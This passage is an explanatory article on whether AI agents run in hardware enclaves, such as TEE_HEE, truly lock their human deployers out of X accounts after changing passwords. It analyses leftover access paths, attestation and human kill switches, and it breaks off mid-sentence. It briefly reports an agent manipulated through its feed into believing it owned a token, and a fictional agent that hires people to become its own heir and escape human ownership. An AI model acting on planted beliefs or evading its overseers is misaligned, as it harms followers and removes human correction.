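# Residual deployer access after an enclave-hosted agent changes its account passwords

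## Accounts, enclaves and what a password change alters

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It reads messages, runs other software, publishes posts and sometimes moves money. Many agents do this through ordinary web accounts opened by a person or team, called the deployer. The deployer chose the first password and normally still knows it.

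Since 2024 some deployers have tried to hand the account over to the agent. They run the agent inside an enclave (or trusted execution environment, TEE), an isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Code in the enclave logs in to the account and replaces the password with a random one that no human has seen, which engineers call a rotation. The deployer then announces that nobody, including the deployer, can post in the agent's name. But a password is only one of several ways into an account. A laptop may stay logged in, and a phone number on file may still receive reset codes. Any access the deployer still has after the rotation is residual access, and the announcement is true only if there is none.

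### Why deployers want to lock themselves out

A post looks the same whether a model wrote it or a person typed it. The AI company Nous Research, which helped build TEE_HEE, an early enclave-hosted agent on X, calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess automaton with a human player hidden inside. A deployer can promise to leave the account alone, or even to forget the password, but an outsider cannot check either promise.

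Doubt about whether deployers keep access matters because many of these agents hold cryptocurrency, or have a token that trades on their reputation. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed thirteen people who had deployed such agents and found that trust was the main motive. One said that people trust an agent with its own keys because no human can then dump the assets. Another, a developer at a cloud infrastructure company, said of the company's agent, "The developer doesn't even have access to its email or Twitter account". The interviewers did not test this claim, and the speaker's employer is in the business of hosting such agents.

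The public has some reason to be suspicious. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) lists cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain, or allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise a token or approve a salary. The evidence cited is three posts on X, so the details deserve caution. Better data exist for Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) measured how regularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Li reasoned that an agent left alone wakes on a schedule, while a human prompting it does not follow one. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li interprets as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li interprets as human influence. Moltbook's design also let anyone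 with an API key (a password for software) post as any registered agent. According to Fortune (2026), the security firm Wiz confirmed that it could change live posts.

Post timing is indirect evidence of who controls an account, because a bot can post erratically and a person can schedule posts on the hour. An observer who checks afterward is mostly guessing, which is why proof in advance appeals to deployers.

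### What an enclave proves

An enclave prevents anyone outside it from reading its memory (confidentiality) or changing its code while it runs (integrity). The processor enforces both protections, even against the machine's administrator. This makes an enclave useful here because the administrator is often the deployer or somebody the deployer pays.

None of this would convince a person at a distance without remote attestation. The hardware computes a hash of the software in the enclave (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software) and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard terms. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. For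 an agent on X, the relying party is any follower who wants to check. The follower, or someone acting for them, builds the program from its published source code, computes the hash and compares it with the signed one.

On Intel's TDX hardware that statement goes by the name of a quote. Nous Research picks out four parts of it:

- a hash of the whole virtual machine image and its start-up parameters;
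- the hardware configuration, which shows whether the firmware is a version known to be secure;
- the chain of signatures leading back to Intel;
- a free field that the program itself fills in.

The free field links a quote to a particular account. If the published code writes the account's username there only after changing the password, a valid quote containing the username is evidence that the change took place.

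Attestation shows which code is running, but somebody still has to read the code to learn what it does. The attestation quote covers only the enclave's machine, so it doesn't show what X's database holds about the account. An enclave also can't keep its own power on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)*, a survey, observes that owning a crypto wallet does not make an agent independent, because operators can still shut down the models or servers it relies on. The same is true of an agent in an enclave. A deployer can silence the agent by shutting it down, but needs access to the account to speak in its name.

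### A key and an account

A cryptocurrency wallet is the easy case. Its private key is a long random number used to sign transactions, and control of the funds depends only on having that number. Code in an enclave can generate the key there and never output it. No earlier copy exists, so there is no earlier access to remove.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, call a key in this condition encumbered, and they write the rule attached to it as a function:

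$$\Gamma(P, m, \mathrm{st}) \to \{0, 1\}$$

The function $\Gamma$ takes a person $P$, a message $m$ and the current state of the system $\mathrm{st}$, and returns 1 if $P$ may have $m$ signed and 0 if not. The blockchain accepts only signed messages and only the enclave can sign, so $\Gamma$ controls every use of the asset. The deployer cannot use the asset if $\Gamma$ returns 0 for them.

Code inside an enclave cannot fully control a web account, because the platform decides who gets in, on its own servers and by its own rules. A password is only one form of evidence of identity that the platform accepts. Austgen and colleagues note in passing that private keys fully control blockchain assets, whereas traditional web services have looser forms of access control, such as password resets. A deployer blocked by the enclave's rule can therefore still get into the account if X lets them reset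 the password.

The account existed before the enclave took it over, and the deployer had to enter the old password for the enclave to log in.

Nous Research notes that the agent could establish authorship without relying on the account by signing every post with a key made in the enclave, with only signed posts counted as its own. That would settle authorship for anyone who checks signatures. I think most followers wouldn't check, and a deployer with access could still delete the signed posts.

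### The account as a set of fields

Sudhodanan and Paverd (2022), in *Pre-hijacked accounts*, offer a convenient way to see what a rotation does. They treat an account as a list of authentication attributes, and they call those attributes with their current values the state of the account. Their specimen has six:

$$S = (\text{username},\ \text{email},\ \text{password},\ \text{linked login},\ \text{sessions},\ \text{phone})$$

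The linked login is the user's identity at an outside provider such as Google or Facebook. The sessions entry holds the identifiers, usually browser cookies, of all logins that are still valid. A password change by itself overwrites the third entry and leaves the other five unchanged.

A new password replaces only part of what Sudhodanan and Paverd classify under "password". They also put every other login secret in that category, including the secret keys behind two-factor codes, and a password change leaves those in place. Their scheme also omits some things that matter for agents. It has no entry for an OAuth token, which lets an outside app act on the account within set limits and without the password, or for an unfinished change of email address, which one of the attacks in the paper depends on.

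A platform can choose to do more when a password changes. Sudhodanan and Paverd recommend that a password reset also sign out all other sessions, invalidate other authentication tokens, cancel pending email changes and ask the user which linked logins, addresses and phone numbers to keep. They made these recommendations after finding that at least 35 of 75 popular services were vulnerable to at least one attack of this kind.

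Some entries can also be used to change others. Anyone who can read the mailbox on file can request a reset link and change the password. *X's Help with two-factor authentication* tells users with a new phone that they can turn off two-factor login from a web session that is already open. Some leftover entries therefore let their holder take back the account, while others only let the holder use it.

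### An example account

Suppose a deployer opens an X account for an agent and runs the account by hand for a few months. The deployer stays logged in on a laptop, connects a scheduling app that publishes queued drafts, and links a Google account as a second way to log in. They also turn on two-factor login by text message. According to *X's How to use two-factor authentication*, X asks for a confirmed email address and a phone number during enrollment, then displays a backup code and suggests keeping a screenshot, which the deployer does.

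The evening before the handover, the deployer asks X to change the account's email to a second address. X sends a message to that address, but the deployer doesn't open it. According to X's *How to update your email address*, the new address stays unconfirmed until somebody clicks "Confirm now".

The deployer starts the enclave and supplies the old password and the code that arrives by text. The program logs in, generates a new password and submits it, and X accepts it.

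| Access path | Field in Sudhodanan and Paverd | What the deployer still has |
|---|---|---|
| Old password | Password | A copy, now useless |
| Email address | Email | The login to the mailbox |
| Phone number | Phone | The SIM card |
| Laptop session | Sessions | A cookie in the browser |
| Scheduling app's token | None | A login at the scheduling app |
| Backup code | Password | The screenshot |
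| Linked Google login | Linked login | The Google account |
| Unconfirmed change of email | None | The unopened message |

Changing the password is enough to end the access in the first row. Whether the access in the other seven ends depends on what X does when a password changes and on what else the enclave's code does while it is logged in.

### The deployer as adversary

The attacker in Sudhodanan and Paverd is an outsider who knows little more than the victim's email address. The attacker opens an account under that address before the victim does, sets up a way to regain access, and waits for the victim to recover the account and start using it. Handing over an agent's account follows the same sequence, with the deployer in the attacker's place and the enclave in the victim's.

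The deployer is much better equipped, though, than an outsider who has to guess which services the victim will join. The deployer was the account's rightful owner, may have copied every old credential, had as long as they liked to prepare, and can truthfully answer questions about the account's history. The enclave does have an advantage over the victims in the study, who suspect nothing, because its developers can assume the worst about the deployer and can have the code check for remaining ways into the account.

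The deployer is limited in two ways. First, they cannot break the hardware, so they cannot read the new password from memory, alter the running code or forge a quote. Real enclaves are not perfect, and *OMNIINTENT (2026)*, a paper on blockchain software, mentions side channels, which are leaks through things like timing. But a deployer who could break an enclave would read the new password directly, and the other paths would hardly matter. Second, the deployer does not work for the platform, so they cannot edit X's database, and they approach X's support desk as any customer would.

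The deployer may well have written the enclave's code and could have included a back door. Attestation does not prevent that, but it lets outsiders confirm that the enclave runs the code they inspected, so any back door would have to be visible in that code.

### Three questions about each path

Three questions apply to each path in the table. Does the path survive the password change? Can code inside the enclave revoke it without help from the deployer or the platform's staff? Can that code verify that the path is gone?

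These three questions can have different answers for the same kind of access. If a platform ends every session when the password changes but doesn't list sessions, the laptop is logged out but the enclave can't confirm it. A scheduling app's token may survive the change but appear in a list of connected apps, where the enclave can see it and revoke it. *Twitter's About third-party apps and log in sessions*, a help page archived in 2019 before the company became X, directed users to a single settings section both to revoke an app's access and to log out active sessions. A screenshot of a backup code is harder to deal with because no settings page can list who has a copy, so the enclave can only try to invalidate the code.

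A deployer's public claims are most directly affected by whether the enclave can detect that old sessions have ended, because attestation covers only what the enclave's code did and the responses it received. A quote can support the statement that the code pressed "log out of all sessions" and received a page reporting success, but even a follower who has checked every hash is relying on X to have stopped accepting the laptop's cookie.

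## The case that rotating and clearing an account locks the deployer out

The people who built the first enclave-hosted accounts on X knew that changing the password would not be enough to keep them out. They argued that a deployer has other ways in only because somebody once logged in and set them up, for example by adding a phone number or connecting an app. Anyone who is logged in can undo these changes from the same settings pages. A program in an enclave can log in too, so it can go through the pages, remove what it finds and produce signed evidence of what it did. After that, the argument goes, the deployer's old credentials no longer work.

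Let $D$ be the set of access paths that the deployer holds just before the handover, and let $R$ be the set that the enclave's code removes. The residual access is then

$$D \setminus R$$

The lockout is complete if this set is empty and the deployer cannot add to it later. Attestation lets outsiders check $R$, but $D$ depends on what the deployer did with the account before the enclave started. The case for a complete lockout therefore depends on making $R$ broad enough that the lockout holds whatever the account's history.

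### TEE_HEE's five requirements

TEE_HEE's builders came from Nous Research and from Teleport, a project that lends out limited access to X accounts through an enclave. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the agent's launch to October 29, 2024. In the builders' view, an account belongs to an agent if the agent can defend it without help. They set five requirements for the X account:

1. Code in the enclave generates the password, and the password never leaves the enclave.
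2. The developer can't take the account over through X's "reset password" procedure. The account therefore has no phone number, and only the AI can open the mailbox attached to it.
3. The mailbox is beyond the developer's reach as well. Either the enclave runs its own email server, or it takes over an existing mailbox that nobody can recover without the password.
4. The account has no connected apps, because an app that the developer authorized earlier may hold an OAuth token that can read and post.
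5. No earlier login session is still open.

The second and third requirements are needed because a deployer who can't open the mailbox may still be able to recover it through another account. The chain of recovery accounts has to end at one the deployer can't recover. The builders ended it with a mailbox at Cock.li, an email provider that doesn't require a recovery address and whose password-change page is easy to script.

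### The handover in order

The program in the enclave runs the Chromium web browser without a visible window. The deployers give it the address and password of a mailbox, and it logs in and checks that the mailbox has no recovery options set. If there are none, it generates a new password and replaces the old one. Without this check, a deployer could leave a recovery address on file and use it to regain the mailbox after the password changes.

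The program next logs in to X, generates another new password and submits it. It changes the account's email address to the mailbox it has just taken over, then deletes any linked phone number, connected apps and sessions.

Last, the program obtains its own OAuth token. It opens a local endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) to ask for permission to read, write and handle direct messages, and the agent grants the permission by logging in to X through the browser. Nous Research says the program uses the token instead of the browser from then on because the interface is cleaner and X's anomaly detection is much less likely to react. TEE_HEE then posted every 30 minutes.

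Suppose the deployer of the example account tries to get back in after this handover. The old password fails. A reset link goes to a mailbox whose password no human knows, and X has no phone number to text a code to. The laptop is logged out, and the scheduling app can no longer publish its queued drafts. This closes most of the obvious routes, and the deployer had to cooperate only once, by supplying the first passwords at the start.

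The program has to secure the mailbox before attaching it to the X account, or the deployer could request a reset link in the interval. It also has to account for open sessions, because a person who is still logged in can add new access paths while the program is removing old ones. If the program disconnected the apps before ending the sessions, a deployer at the laptop might connect another app in between. The program could prevent this by ending the sessions first, or by going through the settings pages again at the end. Nous Research mentions phone numbers, apps and sessions in that order, which may or may not be the order the program follows.

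### When the enclave issues its quote

According to Nous Research, the enclave generates its attestation quote immediately after resetting the account's password. The builders argue that a quote containing the username can therefore exist only once the AI has exclusive ownership of the account. But their own requirements for exclusive ownership also include a cleared phone number, no connected apps and no open sessions, and in the published flow that clearing happens after the password change.

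The gap would matter if the program issued the quote between the two steps. The virtual machine has no root login and no SSH server (the usual way to administer a machine remotely), but the deployer can still stop it. A deployer who stopped it after the quote and before the clearing would have a valid quote and a laptop that might still be logged in, which they could use to post as an agent that was no longer running. The builders could prevent this by having the program issue the quote only after it has cleared the account and checked the result. A follower would have to read the code to see which order the program uses.

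A second, deliberate limit was that TEE_HEE's code released the credentials to its administrator after seven days, so even a perfect lockout would have been temporary.

### Marlin's Twitter Agent Service

In April 2025 Marlin, which offers an enclave service called Oyster, published a second design. Marlin's *X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service* defines an encumbered account as one that "can no longer be accessed or recovered by its original user", which is about as strong as a lockout claim can be. The documentation, *Twitter Agent Service*, instead presents the software mainly as a way to keep X's API keys safe, so that other programs in the same enclave can post verifiably.

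The team began with new accounts. They opened a mailbox at the email provider Tuta, which doesn't require a backup address, and used it to register an X account. They also registered an application on X's developer portal, the site where developers obtain API keys. The software in the enclave then does the following:

1. It logs in to Tuta, generates a new recovery phrase and changes the mailbox password.
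2. It logs in to X and changes that password.
3. It logs in to the developer portal, revokes the old API keys and access tokens, generates new ones and stores them in the enclave.

Marlin's program adds to TEE_HEE's method by issuing a new recovery phrase, a string of words that restores access to a mailbox. At Tuta, this phrase is the only means of recovery. TEE_HEE's program checks for recovery options and proceeds if it finds none. With Marlin's program, even if the deployer wrote down the old phrase, it stops working once the new one is issued.

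The two teams also produce their passwords differently. Marlin's software hashes binary data from the company's key management service and uses the result as the password. The service returns the same data at every start as long as the credentials in the configuration file stay the same, so a restarted enclave can compute the password again without having stored it. This is useful because the published example sets a running time of just 60 minutes. However, followers must also trust the key management service, which has to give that data only to the right program for the password to stay secret.

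Marlin's software is also harder to audit because it relies on browser-use, an AI agent that operates a web browser. An auditor can read a fixed script to see which buttons it will press, but reading the instructions given to an AI model doesn't show for certain what it will do. The setup files ask for an OpenAI API key, which suggests that the model choosing the clicks runs outside the enclave. Checking the finished account is therefore more important here than it was for TEE_HEE.

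To post from the finished account, a person calls a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) with the text and pays 0.0001 ether. Software in the enclave detects the request and publishes the post. The deployer can do this too, and the fee goes to whoever deployed the contract, who may well be the same person. So even if the lockout works perfectly, the deployer can still post from the account. The deployer does lose any private way to post, and can no longer delete posts or change settings by hand.

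### What the verify_encumbrance endpoint reports

Marlin provides a check on the result, an endpoint called verify_encumbrance, and lists five guarantees that it gives:

- only the enclave knows the X password;
- only the enclave knows the mailbox password;
- nobody can recover the X account, because it has no backup email and its email address matches the one supplied at setup;
- the developer portal shows only one app, and the app's name matches the one supplied at setup;
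- the software has regenerated the access tokens and API keys.

The guarantees about the email address and the portal are useful because they describe the account as X shows it, not just the steps the program took. A follower could also use the endpoint to notice a later change if it rechecks the account on every request, but Marlin doesn't specify whether it does.

The guarantee against recovery is too strong. Having no backup email prevents recovery only if email is the only way to recover the account, and TEE_HEE's builders had treated a linked phone number as another way. Marlin doesn't list phone numbers in its steps or its guarantees. The team's own X account was new and may never have had a number. The example account has one, and its SIM card is in the deployer's phone.

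The guarantee about "one app" is easy to misread. The developer portal shows applications that the account's owner has registered in order to obtain API keys. The scheduling app in the example belongs to an outside company, which has its own registration, and the deployer merely authorized it to post. It would not appear in the deployer's portal at all. The endpoint could truthfully report one app while the scheduling company still held a working token. TEE_HEE's fourth requirement covers this case because it concerns the apps connected to the account. (Who owns the registered application is a separate problem.)

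Marlin's *Integrate Twitter Agent Service into Your Enclave Application* describes a check in which the agent and the verifier are two programs from the same software image, sharing configuration files and a data folder. If the developers forgot an access path when they wrote the agent, they could easily have forgotten it in the verifier too. Outsiders can still inspect both programs if they know exactly which version is running. The sample configuration requests the version tagged "latest", but a publisher can attach that tag to a different image at any time. A follower would therefore need the image's hash to identify the version.

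Neither team reports the most direct test, giving someone all the old credentials and devices and asking them to get back in. Marlin offers the endpoint's result and a sample post as evidence that the encumbrance worked. Nous Research points to the published source code and the attestation. This evidence supports the claim that the programs ran, but doesn't show whether the two lists covered everything.

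### The two lists against the example account

The table shows which of the example account's eight access paths each team lists. "Not listed" means only that the team's published description doesn't mention the path. The code may still handle it, or X may close it automatically when the password changes.

| Access path | TEE_HEE, as Nous Research describes it | Twitter Agent Service, as Marlin describes it |
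|---|---|---|
| Old password | Replaces it | Replaces it |
| Email address | Switches the account to a mailbox that the enclave has taken over | Keeps the address, changes the mailbox password and recovery phrase |
| Phone number | Deletes it | Not listed |
| Laptop session | Ends it | Not listed |
| Scheduling app's token | Disconnects the app | Not listed |
| Backup code | Not listed | Not listed for X |
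| Linked Google login | Not listed | Not listed |
| Unconfirmed change of email | Not listed | Not listed |

Both lists and the example omit passkeys and app passwords. A passkey is a cryptographic key on a phone or computer that replaces the password at login. An app password is a separate password for a single program. App passwords are more of a concern for the mailbox than for X, because people typically create them for mail programs that can't handle two-factor login.

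TEE_HEE's description also allows a more generous reading. In a summary further down, Nous Research describes the account as "stripped of all secondary access methods", with phone numbers and connected apps in parentheses. The phrase also covers backup codes, passkeys and linked logins if those two are examples, but not if they are the complete list. The numbered requirements and the flow favor the narrower reading, since they are fairly detailed and include none of the other methods.

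The mailbox has the same ambiguity. The fifth requirement mentions only the X account's sessions, while according to the summary all existing sessions were terminated, with no account named. Marlin lists no logout from Tuta. This may be a more serious gap than a forgotten backup code, because a deployer still logged in to the mailbox could reset the X password and undo the rotation. Whether an old mailbox session survives a password change depends on the email provider.

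Marlin's list is shorter partly because the team started with a new account, which would normally have no scheduling app, linked Google login or unfinished change of address. That is a fair defense of the walkthrough except on sessions, because whoever registered the account and created the developer application had to be logged in. The defense also doesn't help a follower much, since the software accepts any account the deployer supplies, including one with years of history.

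### How the builders could answer the gaps

A developer can add a missing step without changing the method. If X shows linked logins on a settings page, for example, the program can be extended to remove them, and attestation will cover the new step like the others. The same goes for passkeys. The argument for a complete lockout is about what a program could do with a logged-in account. The two published versions were early attempts at this, and TEE_HEE's builders called theirs an experiment.

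No account page can show a credential such as the deployer's screenshot of the backup code, so the software has to invalidate it by replacing the secret. The builders can cite the Tuta recovery phrase, which the software replaced without having to find the copies. An access path escapes both deletion and replacement only if the platform gives a logged-in user no way to remove or invalidate it. The unconfirmed email change may be one such path. TEE_HEE's program sets a new address, which might cancel the earlier request or might leave it waiting for the deployer to confirm it.

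The builders could also argue that some omissions are harmless. A backup code usually replaces the code sent by text, and its holder still needs the password. But a linked Google login lets its holder into the account without a password. If the enclave followed TEE_HEE's published flow exactly on the example account, and X kept the link in place, the deployer could get back in by logging in with Google. It is unclear from the published description whether TEE_HEE's own account ever had such a link. The flow may well have locked out TEE_HEE's developers and still fail to lock out another deployer who uses it.

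### Related designs

*Oyster twitter agent*, an undated outline of a service much like Marlin's, uses a disposable mailbox. The operator opens an X account with an email address that expires after ten minutes and applies for developer access. The agent in the enclave then resets the X password, logs in to the developer portal and regenerates the tokens. Once the address expires, nobody, including the agent, can read a reset link sent to it, provided the email service never issues the same address again. If X later required an emailed code to log in, the agent would be locked out along with its deployer.

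Other work from the same period puts web credentials in enclaves without trying to lock the owner out. Miller (2025), in *Account Encumbrance, bringing the magic of TEEs to Web2 and Web3*, presented storing users' credentials in enclaves as a way to connect web services without the services' permission. *OAuth3*, an undated set of slides, describes the enclave as a password manager that limits what outside apps can do while users keep ownership of their accounts. The slides do not include credential rotation, and they list the robustness of account encumbrance as an open question.

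Teleport's developers had also tried a lighter arrangement for a livestreamed magic show in which volunteers' accounts all posted at once. Sun, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *TEE-enabled Social Games* that the enclave held only an OAuth token for each account and the volunteers kept everything else. Sun and colleagues considered this partial encumbrance sufficient for a low-stakes show, and said they might consider full encumbrance for riskier uses.

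## The case for claiming less, and for keeping a way back

A builder who doubts that an enclave can find and remove every access path has two other options. The first is to leave the account with its human owner and make claims only about something the enclave does hold, such as an OAuth token or a signing key. The second is to deliberately keep a human way into the account and disclose it. A builder can do both, and TEE_HEE's builders described a version of each, even though they claimed exclusive ownership.

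### The argument against exclusive ownership

An enclave can have sole control of a wallet, but X decides who can access an X account and can close the account whatever the enclave does. A builder who says "only the agent can use this account" is therefore making a promise on X's behalf. The builder can vouch only that a certain program ran and that it holds certain secrets.

Nous Research comes close to granting this. Its post describes the whole handover as hard work that the builders had to do because X is not naturally suited to such agents. It adds that agents could run easily on X, TikTok or Stripe if those companies moved part of their login systems into enclaves that outsiders can check. Followers could then verify the platform's side of the arrangement as well as the agent's.

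### What the enclave held in the Bobu show

The magic show that Teleport's developers helped stage is the clearest working example of a smaller claim. The trick needed only one post from each volunteer's X account. The show involved Bobu, a character from the digital-collectibles brand Azuki, and people who hold Bobu tokens vote on how to use him.

X had no permission limited to a single post, so a volunteer who wanted to lend Bobu one post had to authorize an app that could post anything and follow or unfollow anyone. Ordinarily, the app's owner keeps the OAuth tokens and can go on using them after the show, or lose them to malware. Sun and colleagues wanted to prove that neither could happen, so they put the tokens in an enclave whose code would use each one for a single post.

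Each volunteer's authorization passed through the show's website, so the operators had to prove that they could not intercept it there. The enclave generated the website's encryption key and obtained a certificate for it. Public logs record the certificates issued for any web address, so an auditor can list every certificate issued for the show's address between signup and performance and match each to an attestation quote. A certificate with no matching quote would suggest that somebody outside the enclave could have collected authorization tokens.

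The enclave could not enforce the limit of one post alone. A smart contract on the Arbitrum blockchain kept a counter that could only go up, so nobody could use the same authorization twice. If the enclave had kept the count only in its own files, an operator might have restarted it from an older copy in which a used token still looked unused. The blockchain also stored a log of the show, with the accounts and the post. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that false data from QuickNode, which relayed blockchain data to the enclave, could have disrupted the arrangement. Even this modest claim therefore depended on QuickNode as well as the chip maker.

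The volunteers, who kept their accounts, could withdraw consent from X's settings page at any time and could delete the post.

Sun and colleagues thought this was enough because their main worry was an operator tempted to make "just one more post", and because little was at stake. They admitted that they could not rule out government attackers or mistakes. Nobody had audited the software, and they were still developing it close to the performance. If a volunteer changed their mind, the magic show would lose one post, whereas full encumbrance would have required every volunteer to surrender an account.

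They also considered an approach that gives the show no token. With zkTLS, a method for proving what a website sent to a user, each volunteer would post by hand and then submit proof. But a volunteer could choose not to post, so the organizers would need to hold a deposit from each one. With a token in the enclave, volunteers click once and the program posts for them.

### Partial encumbrance for an agent

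The Bobu show protected account owners from the people running the app. The owners' own access was harmless and gave them a remedy if anything went wrong. Partial encumbrance protects an agent's followers much less, because they need protection from the account's owner.

Suppose the deployer keeps full control of the example account and gives the enclave only a token. Attestation can show that the published program controls the token and uses it only as the code allows. It doesn't cover posts the deployer types on a laptop, which appear under the same name. The deployer can also delete the agent's posts or stop it from posting by revoking the token, and so can whoever owns the developer app behind the token.

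A public log like the one for the show would solve part of this problem. If the enclave recorded each of its posts on a blockchain, followers could assume that a person wrote any post missing from the log. The builder could then claim that the logged posts came from the program, which would be true no matter how many people can log in to the account.

### Signing each message

Nous Research's suggestion that the agent sign its posts gives the same result without a log. It works in four steps:

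1. The enclave generates a private key $sk$ and a matching public key $pk$, and never outputs $sk$.
2. The attestation quote includes $pk$, which ties the key to the published code.
3. For each message $m$, the program computes a signature $\sigma = \text{Sign}(sk, m)$ and publishes it with the message.
4. A follower runs a public check, $\text{Ver}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if not.

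TEE_HEE already had most of what it needed to sign its posts. According to *TEE Meme Coin Community*, a post by Phala, the company behind the software framework TEE_HEE ran on, the agent's attestation includes a key for signing transactions or messages. Neither the deployer nor X can produce a valid signature for a new message, even with full control of the X account, so X's support desk no longer matters in establishing who wrote a post.

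If the program signs only the text of each post, the deployer could delete a post from March and publish it again in June, when "I am selling everything" means something different, and the signature would still be valid. The program can prevent this by signing the date along with the text. If it also signs a running number, a follower who sees posts 41 and 43 knows that one is missing, though not who removed it or what it said.

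A signature shows that the enclave's program accepted and published the text, but not that a particular model wrote it. TEE_HEE sent its prompts to OpenRouter, an outside service that passes requests to language models, and its builders state that they trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Locking the deployer out of the account wouldn't prove which model wrote the text either.

The larger drawback is that a post's appearance on the account no longer proves that the agent wrote it. Followers see a name and a picture, and a fake post can move the price of a token before anyone has checked a signature. Likes, follows and profile changes carry no signature to check. A builder who chooses this option protects those who check signatures, including trading programs that could do so automatically, but not ordinary readers, who never will. That may be a reasonable choice for an agent that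 manages money, but it is a poor one for an agent whose whole appeal is that people can read its feed and believe it.

### TEE_HEE's two ways back

Supporters of the second view want some person to keep the ability to step in when an agent goes wrong, as long as everyone knows about that ability and it has limits. Language models make mistakes, and strangers can manipulate them. If the lockout is perfect, only the platform can delete a libelous post or stop the account from promoting a fraud.

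TEE_HEE's builders kept two means of control and announced both. They could cut the power to the single machine that ran the agent. Seven days after launch, the program would also print the account's credentials to its debug log, where the human administrator could read them. Nous Research says the credentials were to be released for recovering the account and for moving it to a new AI owner.

The two abilities don't combine well. Cutting the power stops new posts but leaves the old ones up and doesn't return the account. If the enclave kept the password only in memory, cutting the power before the seventh day would also have destroyed the only copy, and the administrator would have had to go through X to get the account back. Nous Research doesn't describe how the program stored the password or which clock it used to count the seven days. If the program took the time from its host machine,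 an operator might have been able to set the date forward and collect the credentials early.

The release also seems at odds with the project's stated aims. The project's README, which appears in Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), an entry in an index of open-source software, lists "irrevocable delegation" among its core requirements and says the transfer must be technically irreversible. But it later lists a seven-day recovery period for the administrator. Perhaps the builders meant that nobody could reverse the transfer early, but a reader who stopped at the requirements would be misled.

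### What happened after the seven days

The release was due on November 5, 2024, counting from the launch on October 29. There is little evidence of what happened next. Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the project's code on November 7, so the developers were still working two days after the release was due. A post about another agent, *TEE.CEO*, written for the ETHGlobal hackathon in Bangkok that November, describes part of the new agent as running on Intel TDX "alongside tee_hee_he". This suggests TEE_HEE was still operating after the release, although the phrase may only mean that the two used the same kind of hardware.

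Neither source reports whether the administrator logged in, changed the password, moved the account to a new enclave or left everything alone. The builders don't appear to have published what the administrator did.

From November 5 on, followers couldn't rule out that a person with the password had written any given post. But the October quote doesn't expire, and its signatures are still valid in December. Somebody who verified it without reading about the timer would have concluded that the AI still had exclusive control.

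Signed posts would have helped here. Nous Research mentions releasing the account's credentials but not the agent's Ethereum key. If that key stayed in the enclave and the agent had signed its posts with it, followers could still have told the agent's posts from the administrator's.

### Arguments for a human who can step in

The interviews by Hu and colleagues give some practical reasons for keeping a way back. One developer had worked on Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue tokens and breed successors. Adversaries flooded an agent's feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent believed it owned the token. Another interviewee runs an app where agents published material that broke the community's norms, and nobody could delete it. An enclave protects against neither problem, since it runs the program faithfully whatever the agent believes.

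A third interviewee believed their team was legally responsible for whatever its agent did, because the team controlled whether the agent kept running, even though somebody else had launched a coin connected with it. This is a developer's opinion, not a court's. If the interviewee is right, a deployer who can't get into the agent's account may still be responsible for what the agent does there, which is a good reason to want a way in.

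The interviewees proposed several limited powers. One suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. Another wanted a group whose members could jointly approve an agent's upgrade or freeze the agent. Spore.fun's server automatically stopped an agent if the market value of its token fell for two weeks.

Hu and colleagues also state the main objection, that a kill switch defeats the purpose because it leaves a human in control. This objection is strong against a switch that hands over the password, but weaker against one that only stops the agent, because its holder can't speak in the agent's name. The holder could still shape what the agent says over time by stopping it whenever it becomes inconvenient, but would have to do so in public.

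Hu and Fangting (2026) make the most sweeping case for a permanent human owner in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a fictional Ethereum standard dated 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They worry that after the owner dies, an agent with its own wallet can keep paying for its computing while nobody watches it or answers for the harm it does. Under the standard, a registry certifies the death and the heir gets a period to claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, registered humans vote on a new steward, and if the vote fails, the agent passes to a commons.

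Hu and Fangting then attack their own proposal. An impostor bribes the registry to declare a living owner dead, and the protocol itself carries out the theft. They respond by requiring several independent attesters, a waiting period before any transfer and a chance for the supposedly dead owner to object. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks and becomes its own heir. They argue that the contest never ends, because each new check becomes the next target.

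No such standard exists, and the story is about wallets, not X accounts. But its central lesson still applies, which is that a way back is an access path that someone other than the intended person may use. TEE_HEE's release had none of the imagined safeguards, so anyone able to read the debug log on November 5 could have taken the account.

### Who owns an encumbered account

The *OAuth3* slides address human control through legal ownership. Under their proposal, users keep ownership of their accounts and also own the virtual machine that holds the passwords, even though the machine limits what they can do with those passwords. Developers and cloud companies only supply software and infrastructure. A locked-out deployer would then resemble someone who has put their own money in a time-locked safe.

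This helps with an agent's account because a court or an injured person can find the owner, and nobody has to argue that a program can own property. The slides leave open what limits platforms' terms of use set, so the proposal may conflict with what X allows. It also works against a complete lockout, because a deployer who is still the legal owner can truthfully tell X that the account is theirs.

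### Declared ways back and hidden ones

A deployer caught with access might say it was only a safety measure. Whether that defense is fair depends on who knew about the access, when it became available and what it allowed. The table compares TEE_HEE's two announced powers with two paths from the example account, assuming both survived the handover.

| Way in | Who knows of it | When it opens | What it allows |
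|---|---|---|---|
| Release of TEE_HEE's credentials | Anyone who reads the post or the code | After seven days | Full use of the account |
| TEE_HEE's power switch | Anyone who reads the post | At any time | Stopping the agent |
| Open session on the deployer's laptop | The deployer | At any time | Posting, deleting and changing settings |
| Scheduling app's token | The deployer | At any time | Posting through the app |

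Hidden paths aren't always the more powerful ones. The scheduling app's token allows much less than TEE_HEE's released password did, but it is worse because followers don't know when to start doubting the account.

The rule in Austgen and colleagues' notation makes the difference precise. Let $m$ stand for any use of the account and $t$ for the time since launch. TEE_HEE's published rule for its administrator was in effect

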